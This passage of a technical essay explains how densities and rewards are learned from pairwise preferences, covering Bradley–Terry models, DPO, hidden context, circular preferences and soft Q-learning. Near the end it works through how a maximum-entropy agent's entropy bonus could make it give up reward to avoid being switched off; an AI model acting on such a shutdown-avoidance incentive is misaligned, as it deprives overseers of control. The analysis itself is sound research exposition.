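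Dumoulin and colleagues tested this on a made-up density over the numbers from −10 to 10. It had a narrow peak at −2.5 with 40% of the probability and a wider one at 2.5 with the other 60%. A simulated annotator compared 32,768 random pairs, and a small four-layer network learned a reward from the results. Exponentiating and normalising the reward recovered both peaks.

That is a lot of data for a single number. In a separate experiment on sentences of up to 50 tokens, with a vocabulary of 30,000, the same researchers used no more comparisons than that, and training still steered the model. They suggest that the pretrained model may propose only plausible sentences, which leaves much less to learn, or that training may steer the model without capturing the full density. If the second explanation is right, practical reward models don't achieve what the theorem describes.

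*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) notes that in reward modelling, each response typically appears in only one comparison. By contrast, one public leaderboard ranked 130 chatbots from 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 per chatbot. One comparison is far too few to score each response separately, so the network has to rely on similarities between responses.

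The coverage condition also causes problems. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that comparisons determine the relative rewards of two options only if a chain of comparisons links them. If people compare poems only with poems and emails only with emails, adding 5 to the reward of every poem doesn't change the predictions for those comparisons, but it multiplies the weight of poems relative to emails in the density by about 148.

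In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) measured the effect of coverage on real data. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on general-purpose instructions. Two safety-focused datasets covered the test comparisons poorly, and their models ranked 74% and 75% of test pairs correctly. A third dataset had smaller reward gaps but much better coverage, and its model reached 78%. The model trained on the same kind of data as the test reached 82%.

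Pukdee and colleagues also show that a Bradley–Terry reward need not come from anyone's preference density. Developers sometimes create pairs by taking the "preferred" answer from a good generator and the "rejected" one from a bad generator. If the two answers are independent, the fitted reward is log(p₊(x)/p₋(x)), where p₊ and p₋ are the distributions of the good and bad generators. An answer that both generators produce equally often gets a reward of zero, even if it is excellent.

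### Other links between densities and choices

The Luce rule is only one way for a density to produce choices. Dumoulin and colleagues describe a larger family with what they call preference behaviour distribution equations:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(Ω(a) − Ω(b)), where Ω(x) = f(x) log p(x) + g(x) and f(x) > 0

The Luce rule has f = 1 and g = 0. Other choices of f can correct for text length. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, uses f = β and g = −β log π0.

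Their second theorem covers the whole family. If a generative model π predicts choices using its own probabilities, and has the same f and g as the person, the best fit is π = p*. The reasoning in the first proof gives log p*(x) = log π(x) + C/f(x) for some constant C. If C weren't zero, p* would be larger than π everywhere or smaller everywhere, which is impossible because both sets of probabilities sum to one.

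The requirement that f and g match is hard to meet, because they can't be inferred from choices alone. Suppose the people comparing A, B and C correct for how common each option is, so that f = 1 and g = −log π0, with π0 still 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The same choice rates of 73% and 88% then imply a preference density of 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06, which is the tilted distribution calculated earlier. People still choose C over A 88% of the time, but C is now about a twelfth as likely as A. Both accounts fit the data perfectly, so a developer has to choose between them using other evidence, such as psychological studies of how people make comparisons.

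### People as part of a sampler

Psychologists used people's choices to recover densities well before language models were trained on such choices. Sanborn and Griffiths, in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* (2007), started from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard method for sampling from a distribution p that is hard to sample directly. The method keeps a current option x and repeatedly proposes a random alternative y. Under one version, the Barker rule, it moves to y with probability p(y)/(p(y) + p(x)) and otherwise stays at x. If proposals from x to y are as likely as those from y to x, the chain eventually visits each option in proportion to p.

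The Barker rule and the Luce rule are the same formula, so a person can replace the computer at the accept-or-reject step. When the options are B and C from the earlier example, the person's choices move the chain from B to C 73% of the time and from C to B 27% of the time. In the long run the chain spends 2.7 times as long at C as at B, which is the ratio of their densities, and nobody has to calculate Z or fit a reward model.

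To check the method, Sanborn and Griffiths taught people a distribution and tried to recover it from their choices. Participants learned to tell ocean fish, whose heights were spread evenly, from farmed fish, whose heights followed a bell curve. Each of four groups learned a different bell curve, with a mean of 3.66 or 4.72 cm and a standard deviation of 1.3 or 3.1 mm. Participants then saw pairs of fish and chose which came from the farm, and each choice moved a chain one step. The researchers analysed data from forty of the fifty participants, excluding eight whose chains had not converged and two for other reasons.

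The recovered means were close to the true ones, and groups that had learned wider curves produced wider samples, but the samples were generally too spread out. Sanborn and Griffiths suggest that people may have misjudged heights slightly, or that their choices followed a noisier rule in which p(x)^γ replaces p(x), with γ below 1. Under that rule the chain samples from p^γ, which has peaks in the same places as p but is wider. For a bell curve, a γ of 0.25 would double the standard deviation.

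A second experiment used stick figures with nine adjustable dimensions. Chains for giraffes, horses, cats and dogs settled in different regions, and the average figure for each animal looked like that animal, though the paper shows only one participant's results. *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2024) replaced the human participant with GPT-4, asking it which of two colours better matched an object.

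### From winning options to the preference density

A chain needs a person to answer a long sequence of questions, each depending on the last answer. With a fixed set of comparisons, a developer might instead collect all the winning options and train a generative model on them. This gives the wrong density. If we draw both options at random from A, B and C, with repeats allowed, the Luce rule produces these frequencies:

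| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference density | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| Share of winners | 0.197 | 0.333 | 0.469 |

The winners are more evenly spread because two poor options are sometimes compared with each other, and one of them has to win. Also, even an option that wins every comparison can be at most twice as common among the winners as among the options shown.

Raising the winners' density to a power would sharpen it, but no single power recovers all the true ratios. The ratio between A and B requires an exponent of 1.91, and the ratio between B and C requires 2.92.

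Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out the exact correction for continuous options. They use the score of a density, the slope of its logarithm, which points towards more probable options. If the options shown are uniformly distributed, the scores of the preference density p and the winners' density p_w point in the same direction at every x and differ only in length:

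score of p at x = τ(x) × (score of p_w at x)

The multiplier τ(x) is called the tempering field. Let P be the probability that x beats another option, and let s be the noise scale, so that P = σ((log p(x) − log p(other))/s). Their formula then simplifies to

τ(x) = s × (average of P)/(average of P(1 − P))

where the averages cover all the other options. This follows from differentiating p_w, which is proportional to the average of P, since P rises with log p(x) at the rate P(1 − P)/s. For an option that wins nearly every time, 1 − P is tiny and τ is large. Becoming even better would hardly increase its number of wins, so the slope of p_w there needs the most stretching.

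The method has four steps:

1. Train a diffusion model, which generates samples by gradually removing noise, on pairs of winners and losers. Half the time, hide the loser, so that the model also learns the score of the winners alone.
2. Fit an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to the same comparisons to estimate the ratio p(other)/p(x).
3. Put those ratios into the formula to estimate τ(x).
4. Multiply the winners' score by τ(x) and generate samples by taking many small steps in that direction with random noise added.

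The rejected options help because they show where winners are rare, and a version trained only on winners did clearly worse. Step 4 is exact only as the noise level approaches zero, and Mikkola and colleagues haven't worked out how large the error is at higher noise levels. If the options shown aren't uniformly distributed, the method first transforms the space so that they are, which requires knowing the distribution the developer drew them from.

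The main comparison is with the same researchers' previous method, from *Preferential Normalizing Flows* (Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami, 2024). That method represents the density as a normalising flow, a network that reshapes a simple distribution through reversible steps, and treats the winners' density as the target flattened by a constant exponent. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between each estimate and the true density, or how far probability would have to move to correct the estimate. Each test used 1,000 simulated comparisons per dimension.

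| Target | Dimensions | Flow | New method, constant τ | New method, full τ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two moons | 2 | 1.29 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Ring | 2 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| One Gaussian | 4 | 6.12 | 1.69 | 1.40 |
| Star of two Gaussians | 6 | 2.25 | 1.55 | 1.28 |
| Four Gaussians | 10 | 1.41 | 1.10 | 1.33 |
| One Gaussian | 16 | 5.50 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The new method is much more accurate in two and four dimensions. On the ring, the flow put too many samples in the empty centre, where winners are fairly common. The advantage shrinks as the dimensions increase, and in the ten-dimensional test the full τ field did worse than a constant τ. In that test it also did worse than the flow on a second measure, which compares one variable at a time. Mikkola and colleagues attribute this to overestimates of τ, which make the result too narrow. Most of the improvement evidently comes from switching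 to scores and diffusion models, since the constant-τ version beats the flow in every row. The flow was also designed to use rankings of several options, which carry more information than pairs.

They also tried the method on a language model, Claude 3 Haiku, which made 220 judgements about what Californian houses are like. The estimated density resembled real housing data in shape, but its average for local population was 2,998, compared with 1,425 in the data. The flow gave almost the same figure, 2,948. The error could come from the model's beliefs or from using so few comparisons to estimate a density over eight variables, and the experiment doesn't show which.

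### What comparisons can't determine

Normalisation removes the unknown constant in the reward, but the noise scale s is a more serious problem. Choices depend only on log p divided by s, so a sharp density with noisy choices produces the same data as a flat density with careful choices. In an example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), doubling the noise lowers the share of correct judgements on a pair from 90% to 75%.

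For A, B and C, the same 73% and 88% choices fit all of these densities:

| Assumed noise scale s | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.186 | 0.307 | 0.506 |
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.117 | 0.867 |

A larger assumed s gives a sharper density, because someone who chooses more noisily must have a stronger preference to pick B over A 73% of the time. The plain Luce rule sets s to 1 by convention.

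*Preferential Normalizing Flows* proves that without noise, when people always choose the option with the higher density, their choices reveal only the order of the options. The strength of a preference shows only in how inconsistently people choose, so a tired annotator, who chooses less consistently, will appear to have a flatter density than a rested one with the same preferences.

Mikkola and colleagues state in the 2025 paper that exact recovery requires knowing both the type and the amount of noise, but they found their method fairly robust when they assumed a noise scale of 0.78 and generated choices with scales from 0.1 to 5. On a crescent-shaped target, the error, measured by Wasserstein distance, was 0.36 at a true scale of 0.1, 0.37 at the assumed scale and 0.60 at 5. In theory, though, the estimate at a true scale of 5 should approach p^0.16, which is far flatter than the target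 density p. Their targets were narrow shapes, and Wasserstein distance mostly reflects whether samples land in the right place, so the test probably provides little evidence about whether the method gets the relative probabilities right.

Extra assumptions or measurements can fix the scale. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) treats reward as a weighted sum of known components and requires the weights to sum to one, which separates them from the temperature. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that known margins can also fix the scale. In its example, people compare three responses, a, b and c, in pairs, and the model subtracts a known margin from each reward difference before dividing by the scale. The choices determine the scale if the margin for a over c differs from the sum of the margins for a over b and b over c.

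Both solutions measure noise in units of reward. To get a density, someone must still decide how much reward corresponds to a doubling of probability. When the density describes an expert's belief, the expert can settle this by saying whether one outcome is twice as likely as another. When it describes preferences, it is much less clear what, apart from choice frequencies, would make one poem "twice as preferred" as another.

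### Should a system sample from the density?

Mikkola and colleagues mainly want to recover beliefs, such as which settings an engineer expects to work. Sanborn and Griffiths asked which fish came from the farm. In both cases the answer is naturally a distribution, and samples from it are examples of what the person thinks likely. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020), a later method of the same kind, emphasises that the researcher must frame the question so that the choices correspond to a distribution of interest. Asking "Which answer is better?" produces numbers with the same mathematical form, but this doesn't mean that the person wants answers in those proportions.

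Sampling can even reverse a preference. Suppose a menu has two soups, each with weight 3, and ten salads, each with weight 1. The person picks any soup over any salad 75% of the time, but a system that samples from the density serves salad 62.5% of the time because there are more salads. In the two-peaked test of Dumoulin and colleagues, the annotator would likewise choose −2.5 over 2.5 about 73% of the time, but most samples fall around 2.5.

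The density can also include habits the person wouldn't endorse. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that a Bradley–Terry model can perfectly represent a default liking for familiar formats or concise answers, even though people wouldn't value this on reflection. Without further restrictions, we can't separate reward from attention and defaults using the choices alone.

Dumoulin and colleagues say it is not obvious that p* makes a good policy. The case for sampling is stronger for tasks like illustration, where a user might well want to see the whole range of images they consider a good match. Mikkola and colleagues suggest learning a separate density for each person and prompt, which would describe that range.

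Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only to rank responses correctly. A correct ranking is enough for a system that returns the best of several candidates, but the output of a system that samples from the density also depends on the noise scale. In the table above, changing only the assumed scale moves the probability of A, the worst outcome, from 1.6% to 18.6%, and no number of further comparisons between A, B and C would show which figure is right.

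## When people do not choose as the model assumes

A wrong noise scale makes a density too sharp or too flat but leaves the options in the right order. If people don't follow the Luce rule at all, the order can be wrong too. Even with unlimited data, training finds only the reward that best fits their choices, which may not describe what anyone prefers.

### Identical options

Suppose a traveller likes a car and a red bus equally and takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. A traveller who doesn't care about colour will still take the car half the time and split the other half between the buses. The Luce rule, however, gives each of the three equally weighted options a probability of 1/3, so the buses' combined share rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

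Pairwise comparisons don't expose this problem, because the traveller is indifferent in all three pairs and equal weights fit that perfectly. The error appears only when someone uses the weights to predict choices from the full menu, or when a system samples from them.

This problem arises constantly when robots learn from people's movements, because almost any path has countless near-copies. The standard model gives each path a probability proportional to its exponentiated reward. Suppose one path passes an obstacle on the left and three nearly identical paths pass it on the right. A person who doesn't mind which side they take goes left half the time. The model fits this behavior only if the left path has three times the weight of each right-hand path, which at β = 1 means a reward advantage of 1.10, even though the person has no preference between the sides.

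Bobu and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, corrected for this by dividing each path's weight by its total similarity to all the available paths, including itself:

p(x) ∝ exp(r(x)/β)/Σ s(x, y)

The similarity s is 1 for identical paths and falls towards 0 as they differ more. In the traveller's case, each bus has a total similarity of 2 and the car has 1, so the car's probability returns to one half. In a user study, the corrected model explained people's behaviour better than the standard one. However, a designer has to decide what makes two paths similar, and a measure that included colour would count the buses as different again.

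### People who disagree

Comparisons usually come from many people, and developers often train the reward model on them without identifying who made each choice. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated two people tasting pairs of coffees at random temperatures. One liked iced coffee and made 40% of the choices, while the other liked hot coffee and made 60%. Both followed the Luce rule perfectly. A model trained as if one person had made all the choices learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither person enjoyed.

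An example with three drinks shows why. Each person makes half the choices.

| | Iced | Lukewarm | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1's density | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Person 2's density | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Average of the two densities | 0.405 | 0.19 | 0.405 |
| Density learned from their combined choices | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Person 1 picks iced over lukewarm 81% of the time, but person 2 picks lukewarm over iced 95% of the time. Overall, lukewarm wins 57% of comparisons with iced coffee and 57% with hot coffee. Unlike averaging the densities, averaging the choices doesn't preserve how strongly each person prefers a favourite drink, because even the strongest preference counts as only one win per comparison.

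A single person with the density in the last row would make exactly the same pairwise choices, so no amount of anonymous data on these three drinks could show that there were two people.

A continuous range of temperatures provides more clues. In the simulation, many choices between iced and hot coffees were split almost evenly, in a pattern that no single density could reproduce. Dumoulin and colleagues then trained two copies of the model together, treating each choice as coming from one of two people, and recovered both densities without knowing who had made which choice. But they had to know in advance that there were two groups, and the method failed when they tried it on a language model.

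The language-model experiment used two models as simulated annotators, one trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and the other on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. A third model, trained on sentences of all lengths under 50 tokens, learned from simulated comparisons. When each comparison came from one of the two annotators at random, the third model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator did. When the comparisons came from a single annotator whose density was the average of the two, the third model learned to write both short and long sentences.

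The simplest remedy is to record who made each choice and give the reward model that information. Dumoulin and colleagues also suggest using details such as age or location if those details predict which side people take.

### What a reward model averages

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as who is choosing, the criterion they are applying, or the day of the week. They proved that if every pair of options is equally likely to appear, the fitted reward ranks options by their average chance of beating the others, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. Lukewarm coffee comes first because it wins 57% of the time against each of the other two options.

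Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 units to the 20% of users who need it and −1 unit to everyone else. Its average value is 1.2 units, but users prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so training removes it.

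No method can always recover the average value from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data, because each comparison records which answer won but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues find that the ranking is still correct when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. They also warn that giving extreme preferences their full weight could be dangerous. As in any Borda election, annotators can gain by lying, for example by marking down a strong rival to their favourite.

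As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to give each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and the predicted probability that people prefer a to b is

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b))/√(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. The researchers can then calculate how much of the variation in scores comes from the answers themselves and how much from hidden context. They tested this on a dataset in which half the comparisons were about which answer was more helpful and half about which was less harmful. The share due to the answers was 0.89 for the helpfulness half and 0.77 for the harmlessness half, but only 0.53 when they combined the halves without labels.

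They also tried prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. A second version of their method, which spreads probability over a fixed set of scores, did so for 32% when they compared answers by average score, but for only 13% when they used a pessimistic score, the first percentile of each answer's range. This version's accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66% with either comparison, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. These tests involved only reward models, so they don't show how a chatbot trained with those models would behave.

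Pessimism suits that case because people don't want answers that are helpful but dangerous. It would be a mistake for coffee, though. Iced and hot coffee each get a very low score from one of the two people, so a pessimistic system would serve lukewarm coffee.

### Long and short answers

Even one perfectly consistent person can cause trouble if the options differ in length. The probability of a sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks with every token added. Suppose someone's density strongly favours long sentences. Each token has a log probability of −3, and stopping after only 15 tokens adds another −15. A 15-token sentence then has a log probability of −60 and a 40-token sentence has one of −120, so the shorter sentence is still more probable.

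Nearly all samples from this density would be long, because there are so many more long sentences. But the Luce rule compares individual sentences, and the short one is e^60 times as probable, so it is always chosen. Dumoulin and colleagues found that their simulated annotator, though trained only on long sentences, picked sentences of up to 20 tokens over sentences of 30 or more 97% of the time under the plain Luce rule.

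They consider this unrealistic and propose dividing each log probability by the sentence's length |x| before comparing:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(log p(a)/|a| − log p(b)/|b|)

In the example, the short sentence now scores −4 and the long one −3, so the person picks the long one 73% of the time. With this rule, the same simulated annotator picked the short sentence only 5% of the time. Data on real people tend to show a slight preference for longer responses, which is also evidence against the plain rule.

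Suppose people follow the length-adjusted rule, but a developer fits the plain one. With unlimited data, the learned reward is log p(x)/|x| plus a constant. If sensible sentences score about −3 and gibberish about −15, exponentiating makes a sensible sentence roughly 160,000 times as probable as a gibberish one. But with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 10^179 strings of 40 tokens, and nearly all are gibberish, so gibberish gets almost all the probability. The reward would still predict every pairwise choice correctly and could work well for picking the best of a few candidates. A system that sampled from the implied density would produce nonsense unless π0 ruled out the gibberish.

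### Preferences that go in circles

A model that assigns one number to each option cannot represent someone who usually picks A over B, B over C and C over A. If the person makes each of these choices 80% of the time, the best-fitting Luce model gives all three options the same energy and predicts fifty-fifty for every pair, so it describes strong preferences as indifference.

A group can produce this pattern even if each member is consistent. Suppose one person ranks the options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

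Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the single number with a list of numbers, which they call a preference embedding. With two numbers per response, the log-odds that a beats b are

score(a, b) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

If the second number is always 1, the score is a₁ − b₁, as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. But if three responses are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, each beats the next about 70% of the time. Longer lists of numbers can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences.

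The researchers built four datasets of circular preferences from ratings of qualities such as honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Their model predicted all the test comparisons correctly, while the Bradley–Terry model scored between 50% and 63%. The test pairs were different from the training pairs but came from the same dataset. A single-number reward can get at most two of the three comparisons in a circle right, so scores of 62% or 63% are close to the highest possible for that kind of reward.

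The benefits for ordinary data are less clear. On a standard test of reward models, the average score rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small underlying language model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. Zhang and colleagues also used both kinds of reward model to fine-tune a chatbot. After three rounds, the chatbots trained with embeddings had a higher win rate against a reference model in all four set-ups, by 0.7 to 4.1 percentage points. But they also wrote longer answers, and when corrected for length, their win rate was lower in all four, by 1.4 to 4.5 points.

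No energy function can represent circular preferences, so they give us no density to sample from. Some researchers instead treat the problem as a game between two policies and look for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. For A, B and C, that policy chooses each a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. The solution is still a probability distribution, but one chosen to avoid losing.

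### Near-certain choices

Nearly everyone prefers a polite refusal to instructions for poisoning someone. Small errors in estimating preferences this close to unanimous can have large effects on the estimates for other pairs, because the Luce rule links every pair of options. Under this rule, the odds of choosing i over j equal the odds of choosing i over k times the odds of choosing k over j.

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, consider a dataset in which people choose i over k 99% of the time, choose k over j 2% of the time, and never compare i with j. Suppose two training runs produce models that both reproduce the 2% exactly but have slightly different values for the 99%.

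| Learned chance of i over k | Implied chance of i over j |
|---|---|
| 98.01% | 50% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% |

(The paper gives the last figure as about 96%, but its formula gives 99.5%.) The two runs differ by two percentage points on a question in the data but by almost 50 on a question that isn't. Telling 99% from 99.99% takes a few hundred comparisons of the same two responses, but most responses appear in only one comparison. If people always make the same choice, the best-fitting gap in reward is infinite, so developers have to limit the size of rewards in some other way.

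The same uncertainty affects the density. An answer that people reject 99% of the time has 1/99 of the alternative's weight, while one they reject 99.99% of the time has 1/9,999. A system that samples from the density would give the bad answer about a hundred times as often in the first case, even though the two rejection rates differ by less than one percentage point.

To see whether language models show this sensitivity, Xu and Kankanhalli fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on made-up preferences about dogs, cats and birds. One animal beat a second in 99% of their comparisons, and they varied how often the second beat the third. They included no comparisons between the first and the third. In theory, the first animal's chance of beating the third should jump from 0 to 84% as the second's chance of beating the third rises from 0 to 5%. In the trained models, the first animal's chance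 did switch from near 0 to near 100% after fairly small changes in the data, but not always where the theory predicted. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that the model's existing biases and difficulties in training may explain the mismatch.

They conclude that developers must either accept this instability or deliberately weaken strong preferences, which would be a poor choice for a model meant to block dangerous answers. Asking people to rank three or more options reduces the sensitivity but costs more.

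### Values and mistakes

Many people would rather have $100 for certain than an 80% chance of $130, although the gamble pays $104 on average. A model that assumes people value money in proportion to the amount and choose with random errors can't explain why most people take the certain $100. Its best fit is an extremely high temperature β, which treats their choices as almost random. A model that can learn any reward will conclude that the certain $100 is worth more to them, which is correct if they value security but wrong if they have misjudged the odds.

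*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that behaviour alone can't determine what a person prefers. The paper describes a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the person's biases. Even someone who knew what the person would do in every situation couldn't separate the two, because for any reward function, some planner produces the same behaviour.

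Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner, and they find three very simple explanations that fit any behaviour:

- The person values nothing and just happens to act this way.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
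- The person values doing anything except what they do, and gets it wrong every time.

A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to include details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate or wine. This claim about length is a conjecture, and the whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language. Even without the conjecture, a sensible explanation is no simpler than one in which the person has the opposite values and pursues them in the opposite way.

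In the Luce rule, changing the sign of both r and β leaves r/β the same, and with it every choice probability. So a person who usually picks the better option behaves identically to a person with opposite tastes who usually picks the worse one. Models that infer rewards from people's actions, such as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, avoid this ambiguity by assuming that β is positive, which no observation could confirm.

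Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative because they concern what counts as rational behaviour. People must share many of them, since we often agree about when someone is making a mistake. But those judgements vary between cultures, and the order of the questions can change a person's answers about their own values. Asking people which of their choices were mistakes is therefore only partly helpful.

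A wrong assumption about planning can also distort how much people seem to value things. Suppose someone values a prize 10% less for each day they have to wait, and they are indifferent between 1 unit of reward today and the prize in ten days. The prize would be worth about 2.9 units to them if received today. A model that assumes a 1% daily reduction would infer 1.1, and repeating the same question wouldn't correct the error. Asking about the same prize after two days and after thirty would reveal it.

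### Testing the choice model

Every method of learning from choices relies on some assumption about how people choose, and Dumoulin and colleagues argue that developers should state theirs openly. They can then check it, or at least work out what happens if it is wrong. DPO, for example, assumes that people judge answers relative to how common they are under π0. If people follow the plain Luce rule instead, the trained model should approach

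π(x) ∝ π0(x) p*(x)^(1/β)

Simulations at β = 1, 4 and 16 closely matched this formula.

Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a fixed true utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias and always picks the response with the higher total. The difference between an annotator's biases for two responses follows a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve. Under these assumptions, a 73% preference means that 73% of annotators prefer one response, and each annotator would give the same verdict every time. The same formula also describes one person who picks that response 73% of the time. A developer can find out which description is closer to the truth by asking the same people the same question twice.

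Other checks are just as simple. Comparisons among three options will reveal circular preferences, and adding a near-copy of one option to a menu will show whether the copy takes its share of choices from the original or from the other options. If each choice is recorded with the chooser's name, the two coffee drinkers are obvious.

All these checks measure how well a rule predicts choices, so they can't detect the kind of error Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Someone who always takes the certain $100 looks consistent whether they value security or misjudge the odds.

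## Agents that act in proportion to exponentiated value

The Luce rule is a model of how people choose, but a designer can also use it to control an agent. Instead of always taking the action with the highest value, the agent takes each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/β)

Here s is the state (the agent's current situation), a is an action, and Q(s, a) is the total value of taking that action now and following the policy π afterwards. Researchers call π an energy-based policy, with −Q as the energy. Someone who builds an agent to choose inconsistently needs a reason for doing so, whereas a researcher studying people's inconsistent choices only has to describe them.

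### The soft Bellman equations

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, so an agent that knows the values has no reason to vary its actions. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for variety. For a single decision, the agent maximises

J(π) = (expected reward) + β H(π)

To find the best policy, let p(a) = exp(r(a)/β)/Z. Then r(a) = β log p(a) + β log Z, and substituting this into J gives

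J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖p)

Z is the same for every policy and the divergence is never negative, so the best policy is p, with a score of β log Z. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, this policy has an average reward of 1.58 and an entropy of 0.83, which gives a score of 2.41. Always choosing the best action gives a score of 2.

For a series of decisions, we can work backwards. The last state has a value of β log Z. One step earlier, each action brings an immediate reward plus the average value of the state it leads to, and this sum takes the place of the reward. Repeating the step gives the soft Bellman equations:

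Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/β)

Here s′ is the next state, and the discount factor γ, usually just below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The policy is then π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β). As β approaches zero, V(s) approaches the highest Q-value, and the equations become the ordinary Bellman equations.

Suppose one door leads to a room with one action worth 1, and another to a room with three actions worth 0.5 each. An ordinary agent takes the first door. At β = 1, with no discounting, the second room has a soft value of 0.5 + log 3, or about 1.60, so a soft agent takes the second door 65% of the time. The soft agent favours the first door only if β is below about 0.46.

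An older method, Boltzmann exploration, exponentiates ordinary Q-values, which leave out future entropy, and would take the second door 38% of the time. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) stress in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* that Boltzmann exploration varies only the current action, while a maximum-entropy agent also plans to reach states where it will have many good options.

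This can create incentives that nobody intended. Suppose an agent has ten actions at every step, all with a reward of 0, and γ = 0.99. At β = 1, continuing has a soft value of log 10/0.01, or about 230. If being switched off has a value of 0, the agent would give up a lot of reward to stay on. With continuous actions, the incentive can depend on the units. A uniform choice over a range of width 2 has an entropy of 0.69, but in units ten times as large, the width is 0.2 and the entropy is −1.61. An agent with no other rewards would then prefer to stop.

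### Soft Q-learning

A robot's action is usually a list of continuous motor commands. Calculating V(s) then requires an integral over all possible commands, and the agent can't sample from its policy directly because it doesn't know Z. Haarnoja and colleagues dealt with this by training two neural networks. One estimates Q. The other, the sampling network, turns the state and some random noise into an action, so different noise produces different actions. Training repeats four steps:

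1. Take an action from the sampling network, and store the state, action, reward and next state in a memory.
2. Draw a batch of stored experiences. For each next state, sample several actions from a known distribution q and estimate V(s′) as β log(average of exp(Q(s′, a)/β)/q(a)).
3. Adjust the Q network to bring Q(s, a) closer to r + γV(s′). A delayed copy of the network supplies V(s′), which keeps the target from shifting too quickly.
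4. Adjust the sampling network so that its actions better match exp(Q/β).

Dividing by q(a) in the second step corrects for how often each action is sampled. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and a uniform q, the three actions give estimates of 3.0, 8.2 and 22.2 for Z, which average to the correct 11.1. If q is the policy, every action gives exactly 11.1. The current policy is therefore a good choice for q, and using it matters more as the number of possible actions grows.

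The fourth step uses Stein variational gradient descent, which moves each sampled action towards higher Q-values and away from the other samples. It needs only the slope of Q, so Z doesn't have to be computed. Without the push away from other samples, every action would move to a peak of Q. The result would closely resemble DDPG, a leading method at the time, which learns a single action for each state.

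Haarnoja and colleagues compared the two methods in simulation. In the simplest test, a point could move to any of four equally good goals. The soft policy learned routes to all four, while DDPG settled on one at random. In another, a swimming snake earned reward for speed in either direction but could find a larger reward by swimming far enough forward. Every soft policy learned to swim forward, compared with 80% of the DDPG policies. In a third, a four-legged robot had to choose between two passages that looked identical at first, but one was blocked. Every soft policy found the open passage, compared with 60% of the DDPG policies.

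The researchers designed the snake and maze tasks so that success depended on keeping several options open, so these results don't show how much the method helps with ordinary tasks. Another experiment suggests that the method has a more general use in pretraining. The researchers first trained a robot to walk quickly in any direction, then trained it to move along particular corridors. It learned the corridors faster than a DDPG agent that started from scratch. Pretraining with DDPG was much less useful, because that robot had learned to walk in only one arbitrary direction.

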